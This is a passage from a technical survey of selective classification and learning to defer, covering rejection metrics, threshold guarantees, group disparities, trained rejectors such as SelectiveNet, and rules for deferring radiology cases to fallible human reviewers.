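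One objection to the AURC is that a more accurate model gets a lower value even if its confidence is no better at ranking errors (*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, 2026). The excess AURC is meant to correct this by subtracting the area that a perfect ordering of the same answers would give. According to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, the correction is incomplete because the excess still depends on the model's accuracy.

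They also object that the AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Suppose a classifier ranks 100 cases by confidence. An error on the most confident case raises the error rate at every coverage. At the lowest coverage, where the classifier keeps only that case, the error rate is 100%. That error adds about seven times as much to the AURC as an error in 50th place. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, a method ranked worse overall because of a handful of confident errors, even though it was more accurate than the other method and better at ordering its errors. Many of the images behind those confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

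Traub and colleagues propose averaging the share of all cases that the classifier both keeps and gets wrong, which is the same as the area under Chow's error–reject curve. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, this area is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

In the five-group example, this measure is 0.041 for the accurate score and 0.077 for the constant one. An error ranked first now counts about twice as much as one ranked 50th. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this measure changed the top three on five of the datasets.

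A hospital that already knows its deferral rate should compare confidence scores at the coverage it plans to use. Neither area is a good guide here, because both average over coverages the hospital will never use and omit the reviewer's errors.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A hospital can choose the threshold for a target deferral rate using only the model's confidence scores on a sample of recent films, without knowing the correct answers. With a sample of 1,000 films and a target of 20%, the actual deferral rate will typically differ from the target by a percentage point or so because of chance.

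Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate requires labelled cases that the model didn't train on. If the designer picks the threshold that lets the model decide the most cases while meeting the target on this sample, the error rate on new cases may well be above the target, because the threshold probably met it partly by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this luck. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ of missing the target. At each candidate threshold it counts the $n$ held-out cases that the classifier keeps and the $k$ errors among them, and solves

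$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

for $b$. If the true error rate were $b$, a sample with $k$ or fewer errors would occur only with probability $\delta$, so $b$ serves as an upper bound on the error rate. The method then searches for the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound meets the target. It halves the range of candidates at each step and divides $\delta$ by the number of steps, because each step is another chance to be misled. The bound is demanding when data are scarce. With $\delta = 0.001$, even a single threshold with no errors at all needs 688 kept cases to guarantee an error rate of 1%.

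With about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the same $\delta$, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% at 79% coverage, and measured 0.92% on separate test images. On ImageNet they guaranteed at most 2% at 59% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate among kept cases, and only if new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. The proof also has a gap. It treats the threshold at each step as if it were fixed in advance, but from the second step on, the search chooses the threshold using the same labels it uses to calculate the bound. The error rates in the reported tests still stayed below the bounds.

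Gogulapati avoids the problem by fixing the candidate thresholds on separate data and dividing $\delta$ by the number of rules under comparison, which was 315. For a target error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the entropy score could be used to keep 71% of test images after calibration on 250 labelled images, 81% after 500 and 85% after 1,000. At 85% coverage, the actual error rate was 2.05%. The same score could have been used to keep 94% of the images with an error rate of 4.45%, still within the target. Proving that the error rate met the target therefore required about 900 extra referrals per 10,000 images, partly because so many rules were tested at once.

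### When a higher threshold helps

Deferring more of the least confident cases doesn't always make the remaining answers more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy on the kept cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the classifier is no more accurate within any band of confidence than above it. For example, accuracy above a threshold of 0.8 is a weighted average of accuracy between 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracy above 0.9. If the classifier is right on 95% of the cases between 0.8 and 0.9 and 92% of those above 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on the kept cases to 92%.

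The theorem nearly restates what it means for confidence to work, and Doku calls its conditions straightforward. Designers can use it as a check by dividing labelled cases into confidence bands and looking for a band that is less accurate than a less confident one. Passing the check doesn't make a system useful. In Doku's test, a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. No bands were out of order, but the model was right on only 35% of all stays, and reached 93% only when it kept the 3% it was most confident about. The theorem also doesn't account for the reviewer's errors.

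Doku's more informative experiment shows how a confidence score can fail when conditions change. A model predicted film ratings, and its confidence was based on how many earlier ratings it had for the user and the film. For new users, abstaining on the least confident 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the model predicted later ratings from earlier ones, abstaining on 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than not abstaining. A long rating history doesn't help if the user's taste has changed. Disagreement among five models worked better as a confidence measure on the same later ratings, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

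Image classifiers have a similar problem. Rabanser and Papernot tested them on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of artificial corruption, and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the images became less like the training data, the classifiers made more high-confidence errors, which never reach a reviewer, and the ordering of the confidence scores fell further short of a perfect one. A hospital that changes its scanner therefore needs new labelled films to check both the order of the scores and the threshold.

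### Groups with many confident errors

A confidence score that ranks cases well on average can still rank them badly within a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

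On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier abstained on half of all cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues also calculated that the worst group would have done better than it did under the confidence rule if the same numbers of kept right and wrong answers had been spread over the groups at random.

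Signed confidence is a classifier's confidence, counted as positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases nearest zero. Suppose signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred at 1, accuracy is 84% with no abstention and 96% when the classifier abstains on every case between −1 and 1. If the centre is at −0.25, as it might be in a group where a misleading clue points to the wrong answer, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

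Later work finds that the effects differ between groups, by varying amounts. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that after an income classifier abstained on its uncertain cases, the share of high earners it missed differed by as much as 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. In survey data, *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 1.7 points in one demographic group and 11.6 in another, so the same threshold allowed different error rates. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a milder disparity in predicting pupils' answers. The overall abstention rate was 20%, and it was between 19% and 22% for every gender, but it rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

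*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen disparities because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. With deferral, the harm depends on the reviewer, and a group referred more often may be better off if the reviewer is good at those cases. A group with many confident errors doesn't get this benefit, because those cases are not referred.

Separate thresholds for each group can equalise deferral rates but, like the class thresholds described earlier, they don't change how cases within a group are ranked by confidence. Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in all groups. This method requires the group of each training case, which a hospital may not have recorded.

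## Classifiers trained to reject

Setting a confidence threshold on a finished classifier takes almost no work, while training a classifier to reject takes more and may require retraining whenever the deferral rate changes. Researchers have pursued it because a simple classifier's confidence may not be lowest on the cases it is most likely to get wrong, and because a network that doesn't have to answer the hardest cases might do better on the rest. The first reason holds for classifiers that are too simple for their task. For deep networks, a comparison across 44 datasets found that plain softmax confidence did at least as well as the trained alternatives.

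### Learning a separate rejector

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, proposed learning two functions together: a predictor, which chooses the answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the classifier gives it. For a yes-or-no task, let the correct answer $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The sign of the predictor $h(x)$ is the answer, and the classifier keeps the case if the rejector $g(x)$ is positive. If a rejection costs $d$, the predictor–rejector loss on one case has the same form as the earlier rejection objective, with the sign of $g(x)$ determining whether to reject:

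$$L = \mathbb{1}[g(x)>0]\;\mathbb{1}[y\,h(x)\le 0] \;+\; d\;\mathbb{1}[g(x)\le 0].$$

Confidence-only rejection is the special case $g(x) = |h(x)| - \gamma$, where $|h(x)|$ is the confidence and $\gamma$ is the threshold. This is enough if $h$ can take any shape, because Chow's rule is then optimal, but it can fail when the designer restricts $h$ to a simple family, such as straight lines.

Cortes and colleagues show this with an example that uses one measurement and one cutoff. To add numbers to their example, suppose 1,000 patients take a blood test. All 400 with a result above 50 are ill, all 400 with a result between 20 and 50 are healthy, and half of the 200 with a result below 20 are ill. The best cutoff is 50, which gives 100 errors, all on patients below 20. If a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error, the best policy is to reject everyone below 20, for a total loss of 40. But a rule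 that rejects the patients closest to the cutoff would have to reject all 400 healthy patients between 20 and 50 first, which adds at least 80 to the loss. The lowest loss possible under that rule is 100, from rejecting nobody.

The problem in this example is the confidence score. A more flexible model could estimate that half of the patients below 20 are ill and give them a confidence of 0.5. An ordinary threshold would then reject them. The example therefore supports using a separate rejector only when the predictor is too simple to produce good probabilities.

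The loss above jumps between values, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Cortes and colleagues replace it with a convex upper bound, which standard methods can minimise:

$$\max\Big(1+\tfrac12\big(g(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\;\; d\Big(1-\frac{g(x)}{1-2d}\Big),\;\; 0\Big).$$

The first term penalises keeping a case when the answer is wrong or only narrowly right, and the second penalises rejecting it. With no restriction on the two functions and perfect knowledge of the data, minimising this bound leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule. The paper's bound on the loss for new cases includes a term for the complexity of the rejector as well as one for the predictor, so a more flexible rejector needs more training data.

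At a rejection cost of 0.25, the separate rejector had a significantly lower loss than a leading confidence-based method on five of seven small public datasets. Its loss was 0.043 against 0.158 on the skin dataset, and 0.171 against 0.241 on the pima dataset. But on pima it rejected 70% of cases, while the confidence-based method rejected only 5.5%. On the liver dataset it rejected 98% of cases for a loss of 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 from rejecting every case.

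Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the confidence threshold so that both methods rejected the same share of cases. The separate rejector then had a lower error rate among the kept cases on every dataset, for example 3.0% compared with 13.5% on skin, and 4.3% compared with 11.2% on pima. However, the matched result for the australian dataset can't be right. It shows the confidence-based method's error rate rising from 8.1% to 34.9% when its rejection rate rose from 13.6% to 17.2%. Rejecting more cases can't create new errors, so the error rate could have risen to about 8.5% at most.

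With more than two classes, it is harder to find a convex loss that leads to the best pair of functions. In one attempt, *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) derives bounds on how far a trained pair can fall short of the best one.

### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) brought joint training to deep networks. A shared body turns the image into an internal representation, which feeds three output layers, or heads. The prediction head $f$ gives the class probabilities. The selection head $g$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if this number is high enough. The auxiliary head $u$ does the same task as the prediction head, but only during training.

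Let $\ell$ be the usual training loss, which is high when a head gives the correct class a low probability. Let $\phi$ be the average of $g$ over the $m$ training images and $\kappa$ the target coverage. With the weights that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, training minimises

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\frac1m\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}{\phi} + 32\,\max(0,\,\kappa-\phi)^2\right] + \frac12\cdot\frac1m\sum_i \ell(u(x_i),y_i).$$

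The fraction is an average loss in which each image counts in proportion to $g$. If an easy image has a loss of 0.1 and $g = 0.9$, and a hard one has a loss of 2.0 and $g = 0.2$, the weighted average is 0.45. Lowering $g$ on the hard image to 0.1 reduces the average to 0.29, so training pushes the selection head to reject hard images. It also makes the prediction head learn less from them, because their losses have little weight.

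The second term prevents the network from minimising the fraction by keeping only the easiest images. It adds a penalty when coverage falls below the target. For a target of 70%, the penalty is 0.08 at 65% coverage and 1.28 at 50%.

The auxiliary head counts every image equally. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it essential, because without it the network concentrates on part of the training set before it has developed good basic features, and tends to settle on the wrong part. They explain the potential benefit of SelectiveNet with an exam in which students answer five of ten questions. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob has to study all ten, so Alice should do better. The comparison assumes that Alice knows in advance which topics are easiest, whereas a network has to work that out from the same images it is learning to classify.

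SelectiveNet also needs a threshold set after training. A network trained to keep 70% of images kept 77% of the test images when the cutoff for $g$ was 0.5. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by choosing a new cutoff on unlabelled images, as a designer would for any other confidence score.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than an ordinary network of the same basic design with a softmax threshold. At 90% coverage, it misclassified 2.43% of the 9,000 images it kept, or about 219, while the ordinary network misclassified 2.89%, or about 260. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet made about 22 errors and the ordinary network about 29. On pictures of house numbers, the two methods did equally well at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet was slightly better at 90%, with an error rate of 0.82% compared with 0.89%.

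If these gains came from training for a particular coverage, each network should do best at the coverage it was trained for. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained five networks for coverages from 70% to 90% and tested each at all five levels. The matching network had the lowest error rate only at 75%. At 80% and 85%, the network trained for 90% did best. Most of these differences were small enough to be chance, so the matching networks were still close to the best. But at 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the matching one. A hospital could therefore make small changes to its deferral rate without retraining, but perhaps not large ones.

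SelectiveNet is more clearly useful for predicting quantities, where there is no softmax output to use as a confidence score. At 80% coverage, its mean squared error in predicting concrete strength was 30.5, compared with 35.5 for Monte Carlo dropout.

During training $g$ can be any fraction, but in use the network either answers or doesn't. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) addresses this mismatch by drawing yes-or-no selections at random during training, with a smooth approximation that still lets the network learn from them.

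### Abstention as an extra class

Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no selection head. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains, it recasts a task with $L$ classes as one with $L+1$, where the extra class stands for abstention. No training case belongs to that class, so the loss has to give the network a reason to use it. If $s_y$ is the network's score for the correct class and $s_0$ its score for abstention, the loss is

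$$-\log\left(s_y + \frac{s_0}{o}\right).$$

The scores add up to 1, like a gambler's money divided among several bets. A bet on the correct class pays $o$ times the stake, and money on abstention is returned unchanged, so a lower payoff $o$ encourages abstention. With two classes and a payoff of 1.5, the abstention score that minimizes the loss is 0.15 for an image with a 95% chance of belonging to one class, 0.60 at 80% and 1 at 60%.

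A network that minimised this loss perfectly would rank two-class cases by their highest probability, as a softmax threshold does, except for ties among the least certain cases. Any advantage must therefore come from how the loss affects real training, which doesn't minimise it perfectly.

Self-adaptive training also has an abstention class, but uses the network's own predictions to decide which cases belong in it. At first the network trains on the given labels. Later, the weight on each label becomes a running average of the probability the network gives it, and the rest of the weight goes to abstention. Suppose that after each pass through the data, the new weight is nine tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the probability the network currently gives the label. If that probability stays at 0.2, the weight falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten passes, and abstention gets the other 0.52.

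*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares the approaches on CIFAR-10, taking the results for the older methods from their original papers. These are the error rates among kept images:

| Coverage | Self-adaptive training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.37% | 3.49% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 1.93% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.89% |

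At 90% coverage, self-adaptive training made about 86 fewer errors than the softmax threshold on the 10,000 test images. But its network already made 74 fewer errors before rejecting anything, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from better choices of what to reject.

### Testing the selection head

In a 2023 paper, *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the rejection mechanism or the classifier. They trained networks to reject, then kept the classifier but ranked cases by its highest softmax probability instead of the selection head or the abstention score. This gave lower error rates at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. If the selection head had learned something useful that the class probabilities lacked, discarding it should have made the results worse. The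 gains of the earlier methods therefore probably came from a better classifier.

Feng and colleagues also added a term to the training loss based on the entropy of the network's predictions. They were concerned that training with an abstention class leads a network to overfit the easy examples.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, ran a much broader test of 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They tuned each method, trained it on 60% of the data and set its threshold on a separate 10%, for seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided each method's error rate on the cases it kept by the error rate from always predicting the most common class.

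An ensemble of ten networks, using their average softmax confidence, came first at every coverage. A single ordinary network with a softmax threshold was close behind. On tasks with two classes, the ensemble's relative error fell from 0.485 at 99% coverage to 0.365 at 70%, and the single network's fell from 0.488 to 0.363. Deep Gamblers only improved from 0.615 to 0.564. On tasks with more classes, the ensemble's error fell from 0.182 to 0.117 and the single network's from 0.197 to 0.127.

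Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Depending on the coverage and the type of task, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied for best. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers were each significantly worse than the leaders in at least one comparison. SelectiveNet was never significantly worse when softmax confidence replaced its selection head, which supports Feng and colleagues. However, the version of SelectiveNet with the extra entropy term was still significantly worse than the leaders in at least one comparison after the same replacement.

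Methods that train a second model to predict the classifier's errors did no better. One of them, REG, had the same relative error of 0.256 at 99% and 70% coverage on tasks with more than two classes, so rejecting 30% of cases instead of 1% did not reduce it. This may be partly because REG trains its classifier on only half of the training data and uses the rest for the error predictor.

Pugnana and colleagues used one network design per dataset and a single split into training and test data, and they didn't include text. To save computation, they tuned SelectiveNet for only three of the seven coverages. More tuning might improve its results. The benchmark still gives a hospital little reason to start with SelectiveNet, since an ordinary network needs one training run and works at any coverage.

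Some trained rejectors also kept disproportionately few cases of the rarer class, which the average error rate doesn't show. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most 25% of cases, Pugnana and colleagues divided its share of the kept cases by its share of all cases. For SelectiveNet at 70% coverage, the ratio was 0.375. If 100 of 1,000 films show pneumonia, a classifier with that ratio would keep 700 films, including about 26 with pneumonia, and send the radiologist 300, including the other 74. Most of the other methods had a similar bias, with ratios below 0.5 for 11 of the 18. Only two methods, both designed for unequal classes, kept the ratio close to 1.

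The choice of method also affects whether a guaranteed limit on the error rate holds. Pugnana and colleagues applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure for setting such a limit, with a nominal 0.1% chance of exceeding it. The strictest limit they tested was a tenth of the error rate from always predicting the most common class. The softmax ensemble's average error rate was about a third of that limit, while one variant of SelectiveNet averaged 1.84 times the limit and REG almost three times.

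None of the methods reliably rejected images unlike the training data. When Pugnana and colleagues replaced the test images with random pixels, the best method, which used the entropy of an ensemble, still kept 15% of the random images at a target coverage of 70% and 46% at a target of 99%. On a dataset of tissue images, most methods kept nearly all of the random images.

### How much better a rejector could be

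Rabanser and Papernot use as their standard an ideal rejector, which would reject every wrong answer before any right one. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all cases, its accuracy at coverage $\kappa$ with the ideal rejector is 100% when $\kappa$ is at most $a$, and $a/\kappa$ otherwise.

No real rejector can be expected to reach this standard. In the example with five groups of 200 films, the classifier is right on 84.6% of films, so the ideal accuracy at 80% coverage is 100%. The accurate score reaches 90.75% and the constant score 84.6%. The 6.15-point gap between the two scores comes from poor ranking, and a better rejector could close it. The accurate score ranks the groups perfectly but is still 9.25 points below the ideal, and the hospital would need a better classifier or more informative films to close that gap.

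Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five causes: noise in the correct answers, a model too limited for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changed conditions. They also claim that the gap is at most the sum of terms for these causes, but this inequality is false as printed. Suppose 10% of films show pneumonia, nothing distinguishes them from the others, and a classifier always answers "pneumonia". At 5% coverage the gap is 0.90, but the terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 0.10. The list is still a useful guide to what can go wrong, but the formula is not reliable as an error budget.

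Their experiments suggest that much of the effort should go into improving the classifier itself. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal than a small one. The network fell further short on images where human labellers had disagreed most. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly, but less than the ensembles described earlier.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to check whether training a rejector could help. The designer trains a second model to predict, from the classifier's internal representation, whether each answer is right. If this model can't identify errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, ranking answers by confidence is already close to the best available. This check takes much less compute than training a SelectiveNet for each coverage.

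### The missing reviewer

All these methods learn from the classifier's errors, and some also learn from a coverage target, but none uses a reviewer's decisions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) observe in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* that work on rejection either sets a constant penalty for abstaining or leaves the penalty implicit, and so does not account for the quality of the expert who takes over.

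As with the brain scans, a lower error rate on the kept cases doesn't guarantee higher system accuracy. At 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet made about 219 errors on the images it kept and the softmax threshold made about 260, and each would send 1,000 images to a reviewer. If the reviewer got 5% of either set wrong, the totals would be 269 and 310. But the two sets contain different images, so the reviewer's error rate could differ between them. If the reviewer got 10% of SelectiveNet's rejected images wrong and 5% of the softmax threshold's, SelectiveNet's total would rise to 319, and the softmax threshold would be the better choice.

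The predictor–rejector loss can account for the reviewer's accuracy through the cost of rejection. Cortes and colleagues first define this cost as a function $c(x)$ that can differ from case to case, then treat it as constant for simplicity. A hospital that knew its radiologist's error rate on each kind of film could use those rates as the cost. The rejector could then learn to send film A to the radiologist and leave film B to the model.

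## Patterns of human error under which confidence is enough

Sending the model's least confident cases to the reviewer is the best policy if those are also the cases where the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. This holds if the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, or finds the model's hard cases only a little harder than the rest. The policy can be far from the best if the reviewer struggles with the same cases as the model, or is good at only one kind of case.

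### The best rule for a fallible reviewer

Let $p(x)$ be the classifier's chance of being right on case $x$ and $q(x)$ the reviewer's chance. If the classifier keeps the case, the expected loss is $1-p(x)$. If the reviewer takes it, the expected loss is $1-q(x)$ plus the cost $c$ of the review. Deferral is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$q(x) - p(x) > c.$$

The difference on the left is the reviewer advantage. If a radiologist has a 90% chance of reading a film correctly and the classifier has a 75% chance, the advantage is 0.15, and the film should go to the radiologist as long as a reading costs less than 0.15 times as much as an error. As with Chow's rule, choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each film gives the lowest average loss.

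Mozannar and Sontag derived this rule for free reviews and a classifier that always picks the most likely class. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, extended it to any fixed classifier and any review cost. Their reviewer is a second model, because they study cascades, in which a small model answers the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. The result also holds for a human reviewer, because it depends only on the classifier's and the reviewer's chances of being right.

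Both chances are averages over whatever the system can't observe. Two patients' films may look the same to the classifier, but the radiologist, who has read both histories, may be sure about one patient and unsure about the other. Mozannar and Sontag point out that privacy concerns can keep such information from the model. The system can at best compare the classifier's average accuracy with the radiologist's on films that look like these.

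Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) that the best rule has the same form if a hospital caps the deferral rate instead of pricing each reading. The hospital ranks cases by reviewer advantage and defers those with the largest advantage first, until it reaches the cap or the advantage falls to zero. If many cases tie at the cutoff, it again has to choose among them at random to use its whole allowance.

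Okati and colleagues also show that a designer shouldn't calculate the reviewer's loss from the average of several reviewers' answers. Suppose a tumour is 10 mm wide, and half of the radiologists measure it as 8 mm and the other half as 12 mm. The average is exactly right, but each radiologist is off by 2 mm. Only one of them will measure the tumour, so a system that compared the model with the average would defer cases like this too readily.

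### When both rules give the same order

Confidence-only deferral first defers the cases with the lowest $p(x)$, while the optimal rule first defers those with the highest $q(x)-p(x)$. By the ordering lemma of Jitkrittum and colleagues, if the two orders are the same, the two rules have the same system accuracy at every deferral rate. At a rate of 30%, for example, each rule defers the first 30% of cases in its own order, so if the orders match, both rules defer the same cases.

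A reviewer with the same accuracy on every case meets the condition, because the reviewer's advantage over the model then falls by exactly as much as $p(x)$ rises. This is the situation described earlier, in which the reviewer's error rate is added to the penalty for deferring in Chow's rule. The condition can also hold when the reviewer's accuracy varies. If the reviewer is right on 80% of the cases where the model is right on 60%, and on 85% of those where the model is right on 80%, the advantage is 20 points on the harder cases and 5 on the easier ones, so confidence still gives the correct order.

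The lemma assumes that the classifier ranks cases by its true chance of being right, which a real confidence score only approximates. A change in the mix of cases can make that ranking less accurate, even if the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues list such a change as a separate cause of failure.

They also describe the matching order as a necessary condition, although they prove only that it is sufficient. Ties show that it isn't necessary. Suppose the model is right on 60% of one group and 80% of another, and the reviewer is 10 points better on both. The orders don't match, because the groups differ in confidence but tie on reviewer advantage. Yet system accuracy is the same whichever group is deferred first.

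A hospital that will only ever defer 30% of its films needs less than a full match. Both rules have to select the same 30%, in any order. System accuracy depends on the deferred cases only through their total advantage:

$$\text{system accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[p(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(q(x)-p(x))\big],$$

where $r(x)$ is again 1 for a deferred case and 0 for a kept one. Even two rules that select different films are equally accurate if those films have the same total advantage.

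When the rules do differ, the excess risk is the extra loss compared with the optimal rule $r^*$. The formula of Jitkrittum and colleagues can be rearranged as

$$L(r) - L(r^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|q(x)-p(x)-c|\;\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)\neq r^*(x)]\,\big].$$

Each wrong choice about whether to defer raises the expected loss by the difference between the radiologist's and the classifier's accuracies, adjusted for the cost of the review. The radiologist is 5 percentage points less accurate than the classifier on film B, so deferring there adds 0.05 expected errors if reviews are free.

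The number of wrong choices therefore predicts the loss poorly. If a hospital wrongly defers 200 films on which the radiologist is one percentage point less accurate than the model, it can expect two extra errors. If it wrongly leaves 20 films to the model on which the radiologist is 40 points more accurate, it can expect eight. At a fixed deferral rate, each film wrongly sent to the radiologist takes the place of one that should have gone. The expected loss from that swap is the radiologist's accuracy advantage over the model on the film that should have gone, minus the same advantage on the film that went.

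### Misusing confidence and using nothing else

Confidence-only deferral can fall short of the optimum either because a threshold is the wrong way to use the confidence score or because the score leaves out too much about the reviewer. A better rule for using the score solves only the first problem.

Suppose that confidence is calibrated, and let $\bar q(s)$ be the reviewer's average accuracy on cases with confidence $s$. A rule based on confidence alone can't distinguish between cases at the same level, so it should begin with the levels where $\bar q(s)-s$ is largest. A threshold does this at every deferral rate if, for any two levels $s < s'$,

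$$\bar q(s') - \bar q(s) \;\le\; s' - s.$$

For confidence alone to be enough, the reviewer's average accuracy must not rise faster than the model's confidence. Between confidence levels of 0.60 and 0.70, for example, accuracy can rise by up to 10 percentage points, stay the same or fall. If it rises by 20 points, the reviewer helps more on the cases at 0.70, so those should go to the reviewer first.

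If the scores aren't calibrated, the same condition applies to the model's actual accuracy at each confidence level. A hospital can check it by plotting the model's accuracy and the radiologists' accuracy against the confidence score. The condition holds if the radiologists' lead over the model never grows as confidence rises. If their lead is largest in the middle, the best rule based on confidence defers a middle band of scores and leaves the films above and below it to the model. To plot the radiologists' accuracy, the hospital needs them to read a sample of films from every level, including those the model would normally keep.

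*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions based on a probability, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The best decision from the score alone comes from calibrating it and applying the threshold implied by how harmful each kind of error is. This problem involves only one curve, the true rate at each score, whereas deferral also depends on the reviewer's accuracy.

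Even the best rule based on confidence treats films A and B alike, because the classifier has a confidence of 0.60 on both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, and calculate how much it can harm decisions. Their upper bound carries over to deferral with a fixed review cost. If the advantage has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ among cases with the same confidence, treating them all alike adds at most

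$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(\mu-c)^2}\;-\;|\mu-c|\Big)$$

to the loss per case, which is never more than $\sigma/2$.

The radiologist's advantage is 0.35 on film A and −0.05 on film B, so the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.20. If reviews carry no penalty, the bound on the loss is 0.05 per film. The actual loss is 0.025, because the only mistake is deferring film B. If each review carries a penalty of 0.15, the bound and the actual loss both rise to 0.10. The average advantage then equals the penalty, so a rule based on confidence gains nothing by deferring both films. Deferring film A alone would save 0.20 of an error, net of the penalty.

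Variation in the reviewer's accuracy does the most harm where the reviewer's average advantage over the model is close to the cost of a review, and none where the model is nearly always right. On films with a confidence of 0.99, for example, the radiologist's advantage can't exceed 0.01. If a review costs more than that, the model should keep all of these films, however much the radiologist's accuracy varies.

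Jitkrittum and colleagues give a cruder bound that covers both problems. If a system defers according to an estimate of the reviewer's advantage over the model, its excess risk is at most twice the root-mean-square error of that estimate. The bound applies to a confidence threshold set from the reviewer's average accuracy, which treats the reviewer as equally accurate on every case. If the model's confidence is exact and the reviewer's accuracy varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.03, the excess risk is at most 0.06. The actual excess risk is usually much smaller.

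Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of loss can be measured separately. They applied six pretrained language models to 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much recalibration helped, while standard measures of calibration error explained very little. Their estimate of the loss from treating cases with the same score alike explained about half of the variation in how much further training helped, compared with at most a tenth for standard measures. This second estimate tended to understate the gain because the method detects only part of the variation among cases with the same score. The experiments support the method, but none included a reviewer, so they don't show how large either loss is in deferral.

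### Four reviewers with the same average

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films in four groups of 250. The model is right on 95%, 85%, 70% and 55% of the films in these groups, its confidence is calibrated, and its accuracy without a reviewer is 76.25%. The hospital has enough radiologist time for 250 films. The table compares four radiologists who would each get 85% of all the films right:

| Model's accuracy on the group | Even | Gently tracking | Shared blind spot | Specialist |
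|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| 85% | 85% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| 70% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 98% |
| 55% | 85% | 70% | 55% | 57% |
| **System accuracy, confidence-only** | 83.75% | 80% | 76.25% | 76.75% |
| **System accuracy, optimal rule** | 83.75% | 80% | 80% | 83.25% |

Confidence-only deferral always sends the radiologist the group on which the model is 55% accurate. With the radiologist who is equally accurate on every group, this raises accuracy by 30 points on a quarter of the films, or 7.5 points overall. Deferring any other group would raise it less, so the confidence rule is optimal in this case.

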